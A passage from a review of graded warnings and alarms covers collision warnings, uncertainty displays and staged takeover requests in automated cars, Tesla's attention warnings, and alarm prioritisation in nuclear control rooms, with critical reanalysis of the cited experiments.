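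The workload finding has a similar problem. Vogl and colleagues reversed the performance scores so that higher numbers would mean more workload. Undoing the reversal shows that aviators multitasked better with the panel (0.76 and 0.83, against 0.62 and 0.64 without it) and monitored the system slightly better. The aviators' own workload ratings did not differ significantly between the displays. Unless the published averages are wrong, the study gives little reason to think the panel overloaded them.

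The questions also limit what the awareness scores mean. One anticipation question asked how many seconds remained until the next request for a workload rating, which has little to do with flying. One understanding question asked which tasks had been automated in the previous round. Pilots who had approved the handovers themselves would naturally remember them better, which may explain why voluntary handovers did so well on this measure.

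Vogl and colleagues advise designers to avoid persistent confidence readouts, but their experiment did not test one. The panel showed the aviator's workload and the system's rules for acting on it, not how likely the automation was to make a mistake. They also set the automation's reliability at about the same level in every session, so a confidence readout would hardly have changed.

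## Graded collision warnings for drivers

A forward collision warning alerts the driver when the car is closing too fast on something ahead. The driver does all the steering and braking, unlike in cars that ask a person to take over from automation. Most graded versions begin early with a mild cautionary alert that becomes more urgent as the time to collision falls. Time to collision is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing.

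### What an early stage adds

Suppose a car doing 90 km/h comes up behind a lorry doing 36 km/h, so the gap closes at 15 metres per second. A system with time-to-collision thresholds of 5 and 2.5 seconds gives a caution at 75 metres and an alarm at 37.5 metres. If the driver brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the gap shrinks by 18.75 metres before the car slows to the lorry's speed. To avoid a collision, the driver must start braking within 3.75 seconds of the caution, or 1.25 seconds of the alarm. A driver who gets only the alarm and takes 1.5 seconds to start braking will hit the lorry at a relative speed of about 24 km/h.

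The early stage also brings more nuisance alerts, because most approaches that look dangerous five seconds ahead resolve themselves when, for example, the lorry turns off or the driver changes lanes as already planned. In an invented example, 100 approaches fall below five seconds, 10 of those fall below 2.5 seconds, and one would end in a crash, so 1 percent of early alerts and 10 percent of late ones are necessary. Jones (2007), in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, describes this trade-off between earlier warnings and more nuisance alerts as fundamental to collision warnings.

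A single alert has to be intrusive enough to make a distracted driver brake, which makes it too annoying to give early and often. A second stage eases this trade-off because the early alert can be mild. Design guidelines from 1996, summarised in NHTSA's *Automotive Collision Avoidance System Field Operational Test Warning Cue Implementation Summary Report* (2002), recommend a purely visual caution, then an alarm that adds a sound or a vibration.

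### Forty distracted drivers

*Collision Warning Design to Mitigate Driver Distraction* (Lee, Hoffman and Hayes) compared graded and single-stage warnings in a driving simulator. Forty drivers followed a car at 55 mph for three 15-minute drives while handling email by voice. Half had graded warnings and half had single-stage ones. In each group, ten drivers heard a warning sound and ten felt the seat vibrate, and all of them also saw an icon above the instruments.

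The car ahead braked 21 times. The graded warning came on every time, and its loudness or vibration depended on how hard the car braked. The single-stage warning came on only for the three hardest braking events. Only the last of these put drivers on course for a collision.

Seven of the 20 drivers with the single-stage warning crashed, compared with three of the 20 with the graded one. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in seven. Lee and colleagues also measured, in seconds, how close each event came to a collision. The graded warning's advantage was tiny when averaged over all events (5.18 seconds against 5.15) but substantial in the final, dangerous event. The type of signal made no difference to safety, with five crashes each for sound and vibration.

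Lee and colleagues attribute the advantage to the graded warning's early indication that danger was developing. An equally early single-stage warning might have worked as well, as a well-placed single threshold did in the chemical plant, but it would have given far more full-strength alerts. Jones's experiment also does not show whether the benefit came from grading or from earlier warning. Drivers who had early and late alerts responded sooner and avoided hazards better than those with late alerts only, but no group had a single early alert.

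In the nuisance events, the car ahead braked briefly and then sped up again, so drivers had no need to brake. Drivers with the graded warning braked anyway in 7 of 276 cases, and those with the single-stage warning in 14 of 280. Lee and colleagues conclude that grading reduces inappropriate responses. The braking counts alone support this only weakly, since in a simple test that treats every event as independent, a gap this large would occur by chance one time in eight.

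The clearer difference was in nuisance events, where drivers with the graded warning eased off the accelerator without braking 89 percent of the time, against 54 percent with the single-stage warning. This is probably because the single-stage warning did not go off in most of these events. Easing off has little downside and gives the driver a head start if the car ahead then brakes hard, so Lee and colleagues count it as an appropriate response.

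Response latency would have been a misleading measure here, because in mild and moderate events drivers released the accelerator faster when they did not need to respond than when they did. Lee and colleagues attribute this to a few drivers who lifted their foot at once and then assessed the situation, while others looked at the road first.

### Trust depended more on the seat than on the grading

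In a second experiment, 20 drivers tried all four systems for ten minutes each and ranked them. A higher number means more of the quality being ranked. Judging by the averages, the analysis included only 16 drivers' rankings.

| System | Trust | Annoyance | Overall preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded vibration | 3.06 | 2.00 | 2.81 |
| Single-stage vibration | 2.75 | 2.06 | 2.94 |
| Graded sound | 2.13 | 2.88 | 2.06 |
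| Single-stage sound | 2.06 | 3.31 | 2.19 |

In the drivers' rankings, vibration raised trust much more than grading did, although Lee and colleagues conclude that drivers trusted graded warnings more. Drivers trusted graded vibration significantly more than either sound warning, but grading raised the average trust rank by only 0.07 for sound and 0.31 for vibration, and neither difference was significant. Drivers also slightly preferred single-stage vibration to graded vibration overall, although Hoffman, Lee and Hayes, in *Driver Preference of Collision Warning Strategy and Modality*, report a preference for the graded kind.

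The annoyance rankings are more encouraging for grading. Drivers heard or felt three times as many alerts with the graded systems but did not find those systems more annoying. But ten minutes is a short trial, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that attitudes might be quite different after months of use.

### A warning before a skid

Gupta, Bisantz and Singh (2002), in *The effects of adverse condition warning system characteristics on driver performance*, tested an alarm that sounded when a simulated car was likely to skid. The alarm was either binary or graded, and its threshold was either liberal ("high sensitivity") or conservative ("low sensitivity"). These labels do not refer to d′. A control group had no alarm.

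A graded sound with a conservative threshold led to fewer skids than some of the other systems. An earlier conference paper, *Investigation of factors affecting driver performance using adverse condition warning systems* (2001), reports that it also led to fewer skids than no alarm. Drivers with the graded sound kept better control of the car's sideways position. Drivers with the liberal threshold trusted the system less, perhaps because it often sounded when they sensed no danger.

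So the choice of threshold still mattered with a graded signal. The signal may have helped in a way that a collision warning cannot always match, because a driver correcting a slide can hear the sound weaken as the tyres regain their grip, and can use it as feedback on the correction as well as a reason to start one.

### Displays for the US field test

In 2001, General Motors and its supplier Delphi had to choose a collision display for a fleet of test cars. They first tested candidates in a simulator on 80 Delphi employees, in eight groups of ten. To keep drivers from expecting an emergency, the researchers told them the study was checking the simulator's realism. After 12 minutes of following another car, the drivers passed a parked police car, placed there to distract them, just as the car ahead braked hard to a stop.

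The displays appeared to float above the bonnet. The one-stage version showed only a flashing collision icon when a crash was imminent. The two- and three-stage versions first showed a picture of a car that grew larger as the danger increased. A fourth version had a coloured scale with five stages, and a fifth combined the scale with the growing car. Two groups had the three-stage version with a tone, and one of these groups also had seat vibration.

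When following distance was accounted for, drivers braked significantly sooner with every display that included the growing car than with no display. Neither the one-stage display nor the five-stage scale had a significant effect. Two stages worked about as well as three. The number of levels therefore mattered less than whether a driver could see the change at a glance. NHTSA's report suggests that people naturally associate a growing image with an approaching object, whereas a scale changes only in a small part of the display.

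The one-stage display was at a disadvantage because it had no tone. Earlier work for the same agency had found that a single-stage alert did help drivers brake sooner. Adding a tone to the three-stage display did not help further, but the simulator's view was so narrow that drivers could hardly look away from the icon. On a real road, a driver looking over a shoulder would need a sound or a vibration to notice the warning.

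Twelve other drivers then compared four of the displays. Ten ranked the three-stage display first or second, and eight ranked the one-stage display last, though three put it first. The designers chose three stages and let drivers adjust when the cautions began. The most extreme setting removed the cautions and left a single-stage alarm with the same timing as before. The Volpe Center, the independent evaluator, reported that 66 drivers took part in the field test. Since they could choose their own settings, any comparison between drivers who kept the cautions and drivers who removed them would also reflect differences between the drivers themselves.

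Complacent drivers would follow the car ahead more closely because they expect the system to warn them. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (Song and Wolfe, 2026) cites an on-road study in which drivers with collision warnings responded faster but tended to keep shorter distances. None of the field-test displays changed following distance over 12 minutes. A graded display might even counteract the tendency, because it can show drivers that they are too close long before an alarm is due. Dingus and colleagues found in 1997 that drivers kept a longer gap with a four-stage display of this kind.

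### When more alerts slow the driver

Extra alert levels can also cost time, as they did when Shurtleff's participants classified polygons. Hick's law, also known as the Hick-Hyman law, gives the response time for n equally likely signals:

response time = a + b × log₂(n)

where a is the time needed without any choice and b is the extra time for each doubling of the number of signals.

Fitch, Hankey and Kleiner, in *Driver Comprehension of Integrated Collision Avoidance System Alerts*, measured this effect with 24 people driving a real car at 20 mph on a test road. Half were aged 18 to 25 and half were over 65. A vibration at the front of the seat warned of a car ahead, and drivers had to brake as fast as possible. This was the only possible alert in some sessions and one of three or seven in others. The other alerts included warnings about lane changes, sharp turns and red lights. The last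 column of the table below applies the response times to the earlier lorry example, for a driver who reacts only to the alarm.

| Possible alerts | Time to brake | Distance to spare behind the lorry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 s | 6.3 m |
| 3 | 0.94 s | 4.6 m |
| 7 | 1.22 s | 0.5 m |

Only the slowdown from three to seven alerts was statistically significant, and it was steeper than the law predicts from the slowdown between one and three. This is probably because the seven-alert seat used three different patterns at the front, which were harder to tell apart than vibrations in different places. All three patterns meant "brake", so drivers could have ignored the differences, but they still responded more slowly. Older drivers slowed more than younger ones.

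These alerts differed in kind, while the levels of a collision warning differ in urgency and usually arrive in order. A driver who has just seen a caution partly expects the alarm, which should shorten the time needed to choose a response. Fitch and colleagues make a similar point about their own result, since no real threat preceded their alerts. The measured delays are therefore probably longer than those a well-designed graded warning with the same number of levels would cause.

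Even so, they allow a rough comparison with the benefit of earlier notice. Call the extra notice L, the extra choice time D, and the share of emergencies in which the driver acts on the early stage q. Grading saves time on average if

q > D / L

In the lorry example, L is 2.5 seconds. With the 0.11-second delay for three alerts, grading saves time if drivers act on the caution in more than 4 percent of emergencies. With the 0.38-second delay for seven alerts, the threshold is 15 percent. Grading therefore saves time by a wide margin unless drivers habitually wait for the alarm, much as some of Colcombe's pilots delayed responding to amber alerts.

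Grading does harm in some cases that the average does not show. If a car cuts in two seconds ahead, it crosses both thresholds at once, so L is zero and the extra levels only add a delay of a few tenths of a second. That delay may matter more than whole seconds saved in a slow approach that the driver would have handled anyway. An early stage is less useful in a system for sudden hazards, such as crossing traffic at junctions, than in one for motorway driving.

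### Mistimed and false warnings

Song and Wolfe provide evidence against the calculation's assumption that drivers turn all of the extra notice into a faster response. In their first experiment, 46 young drivers watched short dashcam videos and reported whether a hazard was on the left or the right. Three beeps sounded at some point between half a second before the hazard began and a tenth of a second after. In a fifth of the trials with warnings, the beeps were missing.

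Drivers responded faster with beeps than without them, whatever the timing. They responded 0.29 seconds after the hazard began when the beeps started with it, and 0.08 seconds after it began when the beeps came half a second earlier, so half a second of notice saved about 0.21 seconds. If the same proportion held for the lorry, the 2.5 seconds of notice would save only about one second, and the break-even shares would rise to roughly 10 and 36 percent. Accuracy fell by about three percentage points with the earliest beeps, perhaps because drivers responded before they had seen enough.

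The second experiment added false alarms. Half of the videos shown to 48 drivers contained no hazard, and the beeps were right 80 percent of the time for one group and 50 percent for the other. The beeps did not help either group detect hazards faster or more accurately. Most collision warnings could not come close to being right 80 percent of the time, so any system with a liberal early threshold seems unlikely to help drivers detect hazards.

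False alarms may be only part of the explanation. In the first experiment, every video contained a hazard, so a beep could only signal when to answer. Song and Wolfe also point out that their participants were fully attentive and already detected most hazards unaided. A driver distracted by email has more to gain from a warning.

The number of errors may matter too. Song and Wolfe note that simulator studies in which imperfect warnings still helped had eight or fewer false alarms per session, while theirs had at least 20. But in the experiment by Lee and colleagues, drivers with graded warnings received 20 alerts before the one real emergency and showed no sign of ignoring it.

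A plausible reason for the contrast is that those drivers could see that each alert was caused by the car ahead braking. In *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, Lees and Lee distinguish false alarms, which make no sense to the driver, from unnecessary ones. This is much like the distinction between false and nuisance alarms in air traffic control. They found that the two types affected trust and compliance differently. Other studies cited by Song and Wolfe suggest that unnecessary alarms are less harmful than false ones.

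The cautionary stage of a collision warning probably produces mostly unnecessary alarms, since it usually reacts to a vehicle the driver can see. Radar reflections from bridges and road signs cause false alarms, and making the early alert milder does not help the driver understand them. Jones's directional display, which marked the hazard's location, could help drivers understand unnecessary alarms, but in a false alarm it would mark a place where there was no hazard.

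## Uncertainty displays and staged takeover warnings in automated cars

When a car steers and brakes by itself, the driver's job changes from controlling it to supervising it. At Level 2 automation, the driver must watch the road all the time and correct the car's mistakes, whether or not it gives a warning. At Level 3, the driver may do something else, such as write an email, but must take control when the car issues a takeover request.

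A collision warning alerts a driver to a danger, but a driver supervising an automated car also needs to know whether the car can cope with it. Two kinds of graded display can help. An uncertainty display is always on and shows the system's confidence that it can keep driving safely. A staged takeover request appears only when the driver has to take over, and becomes more urgent until they do. In thickening fog, an uncertainty display might drop from high to low confidence over several minutes, leaving the driver to decide how to respond. A staged request might begin with "prepare to take over" and end with a red light, a loud tone and braking.

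### Seven bars, a face and a heartbeat

In 2013, Helldin and colleagues tested an uncertainty display on 59 Swedish drivers in a simulator. The car drove itself through snow, and one group saw seven bars in the instrument cluster that showed how able the car was to keep driving itself. These drivers spent less time looking at the road than the group without the bars, but they took over faster when they had to. They also trusted the automation less.

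So the drivers gained time for other things without responding more slowly. However, takeover speed does not measure how well they steered or braked afterwards. Helldin's later thesis, *Transparency for future semi-automated systems*, covers several kinds of automation and concludes that showing operators how a system reasons and performs can improve their performance and trust calibration, but may also increase their workload and slow their decisions.

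Beller, Heesen and Vollrath (2013), in *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, tested a simpler, binary display. A drawing of a face with an uncertain expression appeared in the instrument cluster when the situation was unclear. Each driver used the automation with and without this display while working on other tasks. With the display, drivers had a longer time to collision when the automation failed, better situation awareness and more knowledge of the automation's fallibility.

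Drivers trusted the automation more with the face display, whereas drivers in Helldin's study trusted it less with the bars. Trust should be high when the car can handle the conditions and low when it can't, so neither result is good or bad in itself, and researchers have to measure trust repeatedly as conditions change.

In *Automation Transparency*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues tested an uncertainty display with 34 drivers in a simulator. The car drove itself at 70 mph on a motorway for 20 minutes, through fog that varied between four levels, while the drivers searched for targets on a tablet. One group also had a display with an animated heartbeat, which rose from 50 beats per minute in clear air to 140 in thick fog. The display flashed red for half a second whenever the rate increased. At the end, with the fog at its thickest, the car issued a takeover request seven seconds before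 it would hit a stopped vehicle, while another car was passing on the right.

| Measure | With heartbeat | Without heartbeat |
|---|---|---|
| Time to first steering or pedal input | 2.09 s | 2.36 s |
| Shortest time to collision | 2.77 s | 1.64 s |
| Strongest sideways acceleration | 1.6 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |

The difference in response time was not significant, but the other two differences were. Making the same lane change 0.27 seconds sooner adds only 0.27 seconds to the time to collision, and the gain here was over a second. Most of the benefit therefore probably came from what drivers did after they first touched the controls, which response time alone would not show. They seem to have been more aware of their surroundings, so they could avoid the stopped vehicle without swerving as hard.

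The eye-tracking data support this explanation. Drivers with the heartbeat display spent 22 percentage points more of their time looking at the road, and 22 points less looking at the tablet, during the 40 seconds of thick fog before the takeover request than during the 40 seconds of clear air before that. The other drivers did not significantly change where they looked, although they could see the same fog through the windscreen.

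Trust also varied with the fog only among drivers who had the display. These drivers also answered more situation-awareness questions correctly halfway through the drive, but the evidence for this difference is weaker than it looks because the statistical test treated each driver's several answers as independent.

Unlike Helldin's bars, the heartbeat did not free drivers to look elsewhere. Drivers with it completed fewer searches, even in clear air, and spent 12 percent of their time before the takeover request looking at the display itself. They reported greater effort than the other group, but their other workload ratings did not differ significantly. In interviews, they particularly disliked having to keep checking the display for changes, which takes up some of the attention it saves.

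Kunze and colleagues conclude that showing several levels of uncertainty helped drivers adapt to the car's changing abilities. Drivers did respond differently to low, intermediate and high uncertainty, but no group in the experiment had a binary display, so a single lamp that lit up in thick fog might have prepared drivers for this takeover just as well. The red flash may also have helped, since it alerted drivers whenever uncertainty rose.

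The heartbeat display was also more accurate than one in a real car would be, because the simulator set it directly from the visibility. A real car would have to estimate its own uncertainty from sensors that fog, glare or dirt may already have degraded. The results therefore show what people can do with good information, as do those for the confidence trend shown to pilots in icing conditions.

### Is it complacent to look away?

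Drivers in Helldin's study looked at the road less when they had the uncertainty bars. Whether this was complacency depends on how much checking the situation required, which a good display changes from moment to moment.

In an invented example, a car drives itself for 1,000 hours and makes 10 errors that would each cause a crash if the driver did not step in. The display shows "uncertain" for 100 of those hours, during which nine of the errors occur, and "confident" for the other 900, during which one occurs. The car therefore makes an error about every 11 hours when the display shows "uncertain" and every 900 hours when it shows "confident". A driver with limited attention is right to watch the road more closely when the display shows "uncertain".

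This doesn't mean that the driver can stop watching when it shows "confident". If a driver who looks away would fail to prevent the crash, looking away is worthwhile only if

errors per hour while "confident" < value of an hour's free attention / cost of a crash

If an hour of free attention is worth $20 and a serious crash costs $1 million, looking away is worthwhile only if the car makes fewer than one unflagged error in 50,000 hours. The car in the example makes 55 times that many. Someone who drove it for an hour a day in the "confident" state and never looked up would crash about every two and a half years. The display can therefore justify paying more attention at some moments and less at others, without justifying paying none.

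Drivers can't easily learn from experience whether a display meets this standard, because 50,000 hours of driving at an hour a day takes 137 years. Even if the car were far too unreliable, nearly all drivers would see nothing go wrong while the display showed "confident", and each uneventful hour would give them more reason to look away.

The fast takeovers in Helldin's experiment are consistent with justified reliance, but they do not rule out complacency. A driver who sensibly shifts attention according to the display and one who trusts it blindly will both respond well when it warns them. Their responses will differ only if the car fails while the display shows confidence. Whether drivers should look away at all also depends on the level of automation. At Level 2, the driver is responsible for watching the road throughout, so a display that encourages them to look away works against the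 system's design. At Level 3, looking away is an intended use, and the manufacturer has to make sure that the takeover request comes in time.

### When the car does not know it is wrong

A silent failure is an error for which the car gives no warning, often because it has not detected the problem. If its cameras miss a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, software that calculates confidence from the objects it has detected may show high confidence that the road is empty. An uncertainty display is least useful in this case, and it may do harm if the driver has learned to look away when confidence is high.

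Test-track experiments for NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, show how badly people can cope when automation fails without warning. In one of three experiments reported in *Human Factors Evaluation of Level 2 and Level 3 Automated Driving Concepts* (Blanco, Atwood and colleagues, 2015), 56 people rode in a Level 2 car while doing tasks such as sending emails. An experimenter in the car occasionally made it drift out of its lane without telling them. Only one of 54 people had to be told to take over when a light and a vibrating seat alerted them as the drift began, compared with 23 of 49 without the alert. Those who responded without the alert or being told took 4.4 seconds on average to regain control, compared with 2.4 seconds with the alert. The true gap is larger because the 4.4-second average excludes everyone who never responded.

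One way to help drivers notice such failures is to show what the car has detected and what it plans to do. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested this in a simulator with 48 drivers who were familiar with driver-assistance systems. The displays appeared to lie on the road ahead. One group saw coloured boxes around the objects the car had detected, another saw the car's planned path, a third saw both, and a fourth had no display. Half of each group drove by day and half by night. Every driver went through six silent failures. The hazard was in plain view in three of them (roadworks, for example) and hidden at first in the other three (a pedestrian behind a parked car, for example).

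During a failure, the display omitted the box around the hazard, showed the planned path running straight through the hazard, or did both. Wang and colleagues left out numerical confidence scores to avoid overloading drivers, so the displays were not graded. A driver who sees a pedestrian without a box can work out that the car may not brake, which a confidence score based on detected objects cannot reveal. But the driver has to spot the pedestrian first, so the displays mainly help people who are already watching the road.

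The boxes raised drivers' ratings of their own situation awareness by 0.6 points compared with no display (the average was 5.2). Showing the path as well removed most of this benefit, possibly because it cluttered the view. None of the displays had a significant direct effect on whether drivers took over in time. With only 12 drivers per display, the study had a 43 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so it could easily have missed one.

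Wang and colleagues argue that the displays helped indirectly by raising drivers' awareness, which made a successful takeover more likely. The order of the measurements weakens this argument. Drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they already knew whether they had taken over in time, so those who had succeeded may have concluded that they had been aware. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the outcome can influence such ratings. The data are also incomplete. Forty-eight drivers with six events each should produce 288 outcomes, but the published counts include only 186 successful takeovers and 32 failures to take over.

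Light and visibility mattered far more than the displays. The odds of a successful takeover were about 15 times higher by day than at night, and nine times higher when the hazard was in plain view than when it was hidden at first. Wang and colleagues report in their results that awareness was lower at night, but in their discussion they describe a "night-time vigilance effect" in which it was higher. Their published estimate supports lower awareness at night.

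The effect on trust is more worrying. Drivers who saw the planned path trusted the car 16 points more than those with no display, and those who saw both the path and the boxes trusted it 21 points more. The overall average was 46. The car had just failed six times in a row, and neither group was significantly better at taking over than drivers with no display. Showing drivers a car's planned path may reassure them even when that path leads to a collision.

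### Takeover requests in four phases

A staged takeover request can help only if the car can predict that the driver will have to take over, for example when its map shows roadworks ahead. Drivers take a median of about 2.5 seconds to resume control in urgent situations, but some take up to 15 seconds. An early warning stage is mainly useful for these slower drivers, who may have to put down a laptop and work out what the traffic is doing.

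Blanco and colleagues tested a long version of such a request on 25 people, who could use a tablet while the car drove itself. It had four phases:

| Starts after | Signal |
|---|---|
| 0 s | A short tone, a message to prepare for manual control, and a countdown |
| 20 s | A spoken request to turn off the automation |
| 30 s | A repeated tone, an orange light and an instruction to turn it off now |
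| 40 s | A repeated urgent tone, a red light, the same instruction, and braking |

People regained control an average of 17 seconds after the staged request began, compared with 2.3 seconds after an urgent request without earlier stages. But the staged request's urgent phase would not have started until 40 seconds in, so people were in control 23 seconds before it on average, and nobody waited even for the third phase. They were also following instructions, since the message asked them to prepare and the countdown showed how long they had.

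Drivers may learn to treat the early stages as spare time. These participants received the staged request only once, with nothing dangerous ahead. After months of requests that left plenty of time, drivers might habitually finish their email before taking over. They would then be poorly prepared for a request that skipped the early stages because the car had noticed the problem late. After reactivating the automation, participants let go of the steering wheel in 1.4 seconds if they had just had a staged request, but took 2.7 seconds if they had just had an urgent one because of a box on the road. A gentle handover may therefore leave people less wary of the automation than an alarming one.

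The experiment did not compare how well people drove after taking over. Like Jones's test of collision warnings, it also did not include a single early alert for comparison, so it cannot separate the effect of the stages from the effect of the extra time.

Another of the track experiments suggests that an alert's visibility or feel can matter more than its grade. Twenty-five people received cautionary, urgent and staged alerts while doing visually demanding tasks in a Level 2 car. When the alert was only a light, they took 6.3 seconds to regain control after a yellow caution and 2.9 seconds after a red alarm, and some missed the yellow light. When the seat also vibrated, they responded as fast to cautions as to alarms. A slow response to a mild alert can therefore mean that the driver judged it less urgent or did not see it.

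People also differ in how they respond to early alerts. Nonoyama, Takahashi and Karikawa (2025), in *Study on Effectiveness of Advisory Preliminary Alarms on Driver's Behavior*, combined an advisory alert, given when there was time to spare, with a more reliable alert given when there was none. Eye tracking in their first simulator experiment showed that participants responded differently to the alerts despite receiving the same instructions. The second experiment added a questionnaire about trust and a standard test of risk-taking, in which people inflate a virtual balloon that may burst. After comparing these results with the eye-tracking data, Nonoyama and colleagues suggest that risk perception and confidence in the alarms may influence how people respond. If so, an average response time could hide the difference between drivers who look up at the first advisory alert and those who habitually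 wait for the urgent one.

### Warnings about the driver's attention

Today's cars also use staged warnings to keep Level 2 drivers watching the road. The warnings escalate the longer the driver is inattentive, whether or not there is danger ahead.

Blanco and colleagues tested such prompts in the experiment with the lane drifts. One group received a prompt after looking away from the road for two seconds, another after seven, and a third received none. Each prompt began with a light, then added a vibrating seat after five seconds and a sound after five more. The two-second prompts kept people most attentive over the whole experiment. The seven-second prompts made people look at the road more after each prompt, but only because they had been watching it so little before.

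Some participants ignored the light and reacted only when the seat vibrated. With the seven-second prompt, they went 12 seconds without watching the road, travelling about 320 metres at the test speed of 60 mph. Participants also responded to prompts more slowly over time, taking 2.4 seconds in the first hour and 3.0 seconds in the second and third. Blanco and colleagues suggest that this was because the prompts did not signal anything wrong with the car. Such a prompt can seem like a false alarm to the driver even when the system has correctly detected inattention.

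Tesla's Autopilot is the best-known deployed system with escalating attention warnings. It checks for force on the steering wheel, and many cars also have a camera that monitors the driver. If the driver does not respond, the car shows a message and flashes the display, then sounds chimes. If the driver still does not respond, the car slows down and disables Autosteer, Autopilot's steering feature, for the rest of the drive.

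NHTSA investigated whether these warnings kept drivers engaged and identified 467 relevant crashes. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle although an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. The agency concluded that the system for keeping drivers engaged was too weak given how freely they could use Autopilot. The crash counts do not show how often drivers ignored a warning or never received one. A sensor on the steering wheel can detect a hand but not whether the driver is looking at the road, so a driver can read a phone without triggering a warning.

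In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to install a software update. The update made the visual warnings more prominent, added checks when drivers switched on Autosteer or used it away from motorways, and suspended Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to stay attentive. Because the suspension continues after the drive ends, drivers have a reason to respond to early warnings even when the road looks safe.

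NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 but immediately opened another into whether the remedy was adequate. It cited crashes in cars that had received the update and the results of its own preliminary tests. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. In January 2026, Tesla stopped including Autosteer as standard on new cars in the United States and Canada, but cars already sold with the feature kept it.

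## Alarms ranked by priority in control rooms and hospitals

Designers of control rooms and hospital systems grade alarms mainly to show which ones to deal with first. An operator in a power station may face dozens of alarms within minutes, and a hospital doctor may get several while writing one patient's prescriptions, whereas a driver usually has one warning to deal with at a time.

An alarm's priority normally depends on how bad the outcome will be if nobody acts and how much time remains to prevent it. In a hypothetical example, three alarms sound at once in a chemical plant, and each problem takes the operator four minutes to fix.

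| Alarm | Loss if ignored | Time left | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter clogging | $5,000 | 2 hours | Low |
| Tank overfilling | $50,000 | 10 minutes | Medium |
| Cooling pump stopped | $2 million | 5 minutes | High |

An operator who works through the alarms in this order fixes the pump after 12 minutes, seven minutes too late. An operator who starts with the highest-priority alarm fixes all three problems in time. All three alarms are true, so a display that graded them only by likelihood would not have helped.

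Ranking alarms by severity alone can also mislead operators. If the tank had five minutes left and the pump ten, the operator would have to fix the tank first to prevent both losses, although a spill costs much less than a damaged reactor.

### Alarm floods

In an alarm flood, alarms arrive faster than operators can read them. The best-known case is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. According to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance* (2000), more than 100 alarms came on in the first few minutes, and operators struggled to tell the important ones from the rest. Some important alarms were out of their direct view and sounded the same as minor ones. A single button silenced every alarm and stopped all the lights flashing, so operators could not quiet minor alarms without also losing the sound and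 flashing of important ones.

Ranking helps in an alarm flood only if few alarms have the top rank. Suppose 100 alarms come on, five need immediate action, and reading each one takes ten seconds. If the top rank contains those five and five others, the operator can read all of it in under two minutes, and half of the alarms they read will need immediate action. If it contains those five and 55 others, reading it takes ten minutes and only one alarm in 12 needs immediate action.

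Too many alarms can end up in the top rank even when each ranking decision looks sensible, because an engineer may be blamed for an accident after ranking an alarm too low, whereas ranking it too high only adds one more alarm to the list. A fixed rank also doesn't change with the state of the plant. Low flow through a pump is serious when the pump should be running, but doesn't matter after an operator has switched it off. Some systems therefore analyse alarms before displaying them, and demote or hide those that are irrelevant in the plant's current state.

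### Six crews, eight alarm systems

Brookhaven tested such systems with 12 professional operators from the Loviisa nuclear plant in Finland. The operators worked in six crews, each with a reactor operator and a turbine operator, in a full simulator at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. The researchers varied three features of the alarm system.

The first factor was the display, which had three versions. The tile version gave each of about 1,400 alarms a fixed place across eight screens. The mixed version showed only the important alarms as tiles and added a message list. The integrated version showed important alarms in diagrams of the plant, also with a message list.

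The second feature was how many alarms the system took off the main display. It removed none, about half (nuisance alarms, such as those from equipment that was not in operation), or about three-quarters (nuisance alarms and those that repeated what operators already knew). The third feature was what happened to the removed alarms. The system either demoted them to a separate list, without a sound, or hid them unless an operator asked to see them.

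The researchers tested only eight combinations because testing all of them would have been too expensive. Each crew completed 16 trials, using each combination once in a simple scenario and once in a complex one. Scenarios lasted 30 to 45 minutes and ranged from a turbine trip to a ruptured steam generator tube.

An expert scored how many of the necessary detections and actions each crew completed, giving more weight to the important ones. The simulator recorded how far key readings, such as pressures and water levels, strayed from their ideal values. The table averages the published results for simple and complex scenarios. Higher task scores and lower plant deviations are better.

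| Display | Alarms removed | Removed alarms | Task score | Plant deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiles | None | – | 79 | 0.9 |
| Tiles | Half | Hidden | 79 | 0.8 |
| Mixed | None | – | 78 | 0.8 |
| Mixed | Half | Separate list | 66 | 0.8 |
| Mixed | Half | Hidden | 70 | 0.9 |
| Mixed | Three-quarters | Separate list | 73 | 0.8 |
| Mixed | Three-quarters | Hidden | 80 | 1.1 |
| Integrated | Half | Hidden | 77 | 1.1 |

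Every crew detected the disturbances and handled them effectively, and no feature of the alarm system significantly affected plant deviation. Task scores were significantly better when the mixed display removed three-quarters of the alarms than when it removed half (76 against 68). But crews did just as well when it removed none, so the result does not show that fewer alarms are better. Brookhaven also ran many tests and counted any result with p below 0.1 as significant, so some of the positive findings are probably due to chance.

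The best display may depend on how complex the scenario is. Crews scored higher with tiles than with the mixed display in simple scenarios (88 against 75) but slightly lower in complex ones (70 against 73). Operators liked being able to recognise an alarm by its position, but said new alarms became hard to find once many tiles were lit.

A 1985 experiment that Brookhaven describes also found little benefit from removing alarms. Baker and colleagues tested seven two-person crews with three alarm systems, two of which filtered out about half of the alarms. The systems did not differ significantly in how well crews diagnosed the problem, checked it or acted on it.

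### Demoting alarms or hiding them

Demotion was the Halden experiment's closest equivalent to graded alerting because it keeps minor alarms in view at a lower rank. The researchers measured situation awareness by pausing the simulation to ask questions. The table averages the published scores for the four combinations that can be compared directly. Higher scores indicate better awareness.

| Removed alarms | Early in the scenario | Late in the scenario |
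|---|---|---|
| Separate list | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| Hidden | 0.71 | 0.57 |

Operators had better awareness early on and worse awareness later when alarms were hidden, and this reversal was one of the experiment's stronger statistical results (p < 0.01). This may be because minor alarms distract operators while they work out what has gone wrong, but later help them track the plant's response. Operators did say that after a reactor shutdown they use many alarms to confirm that equipment has behaved as expected. Brookhaven could not explain the early advantage of hiding alarms, and found no sign that the later drop in awareness harmed performance.

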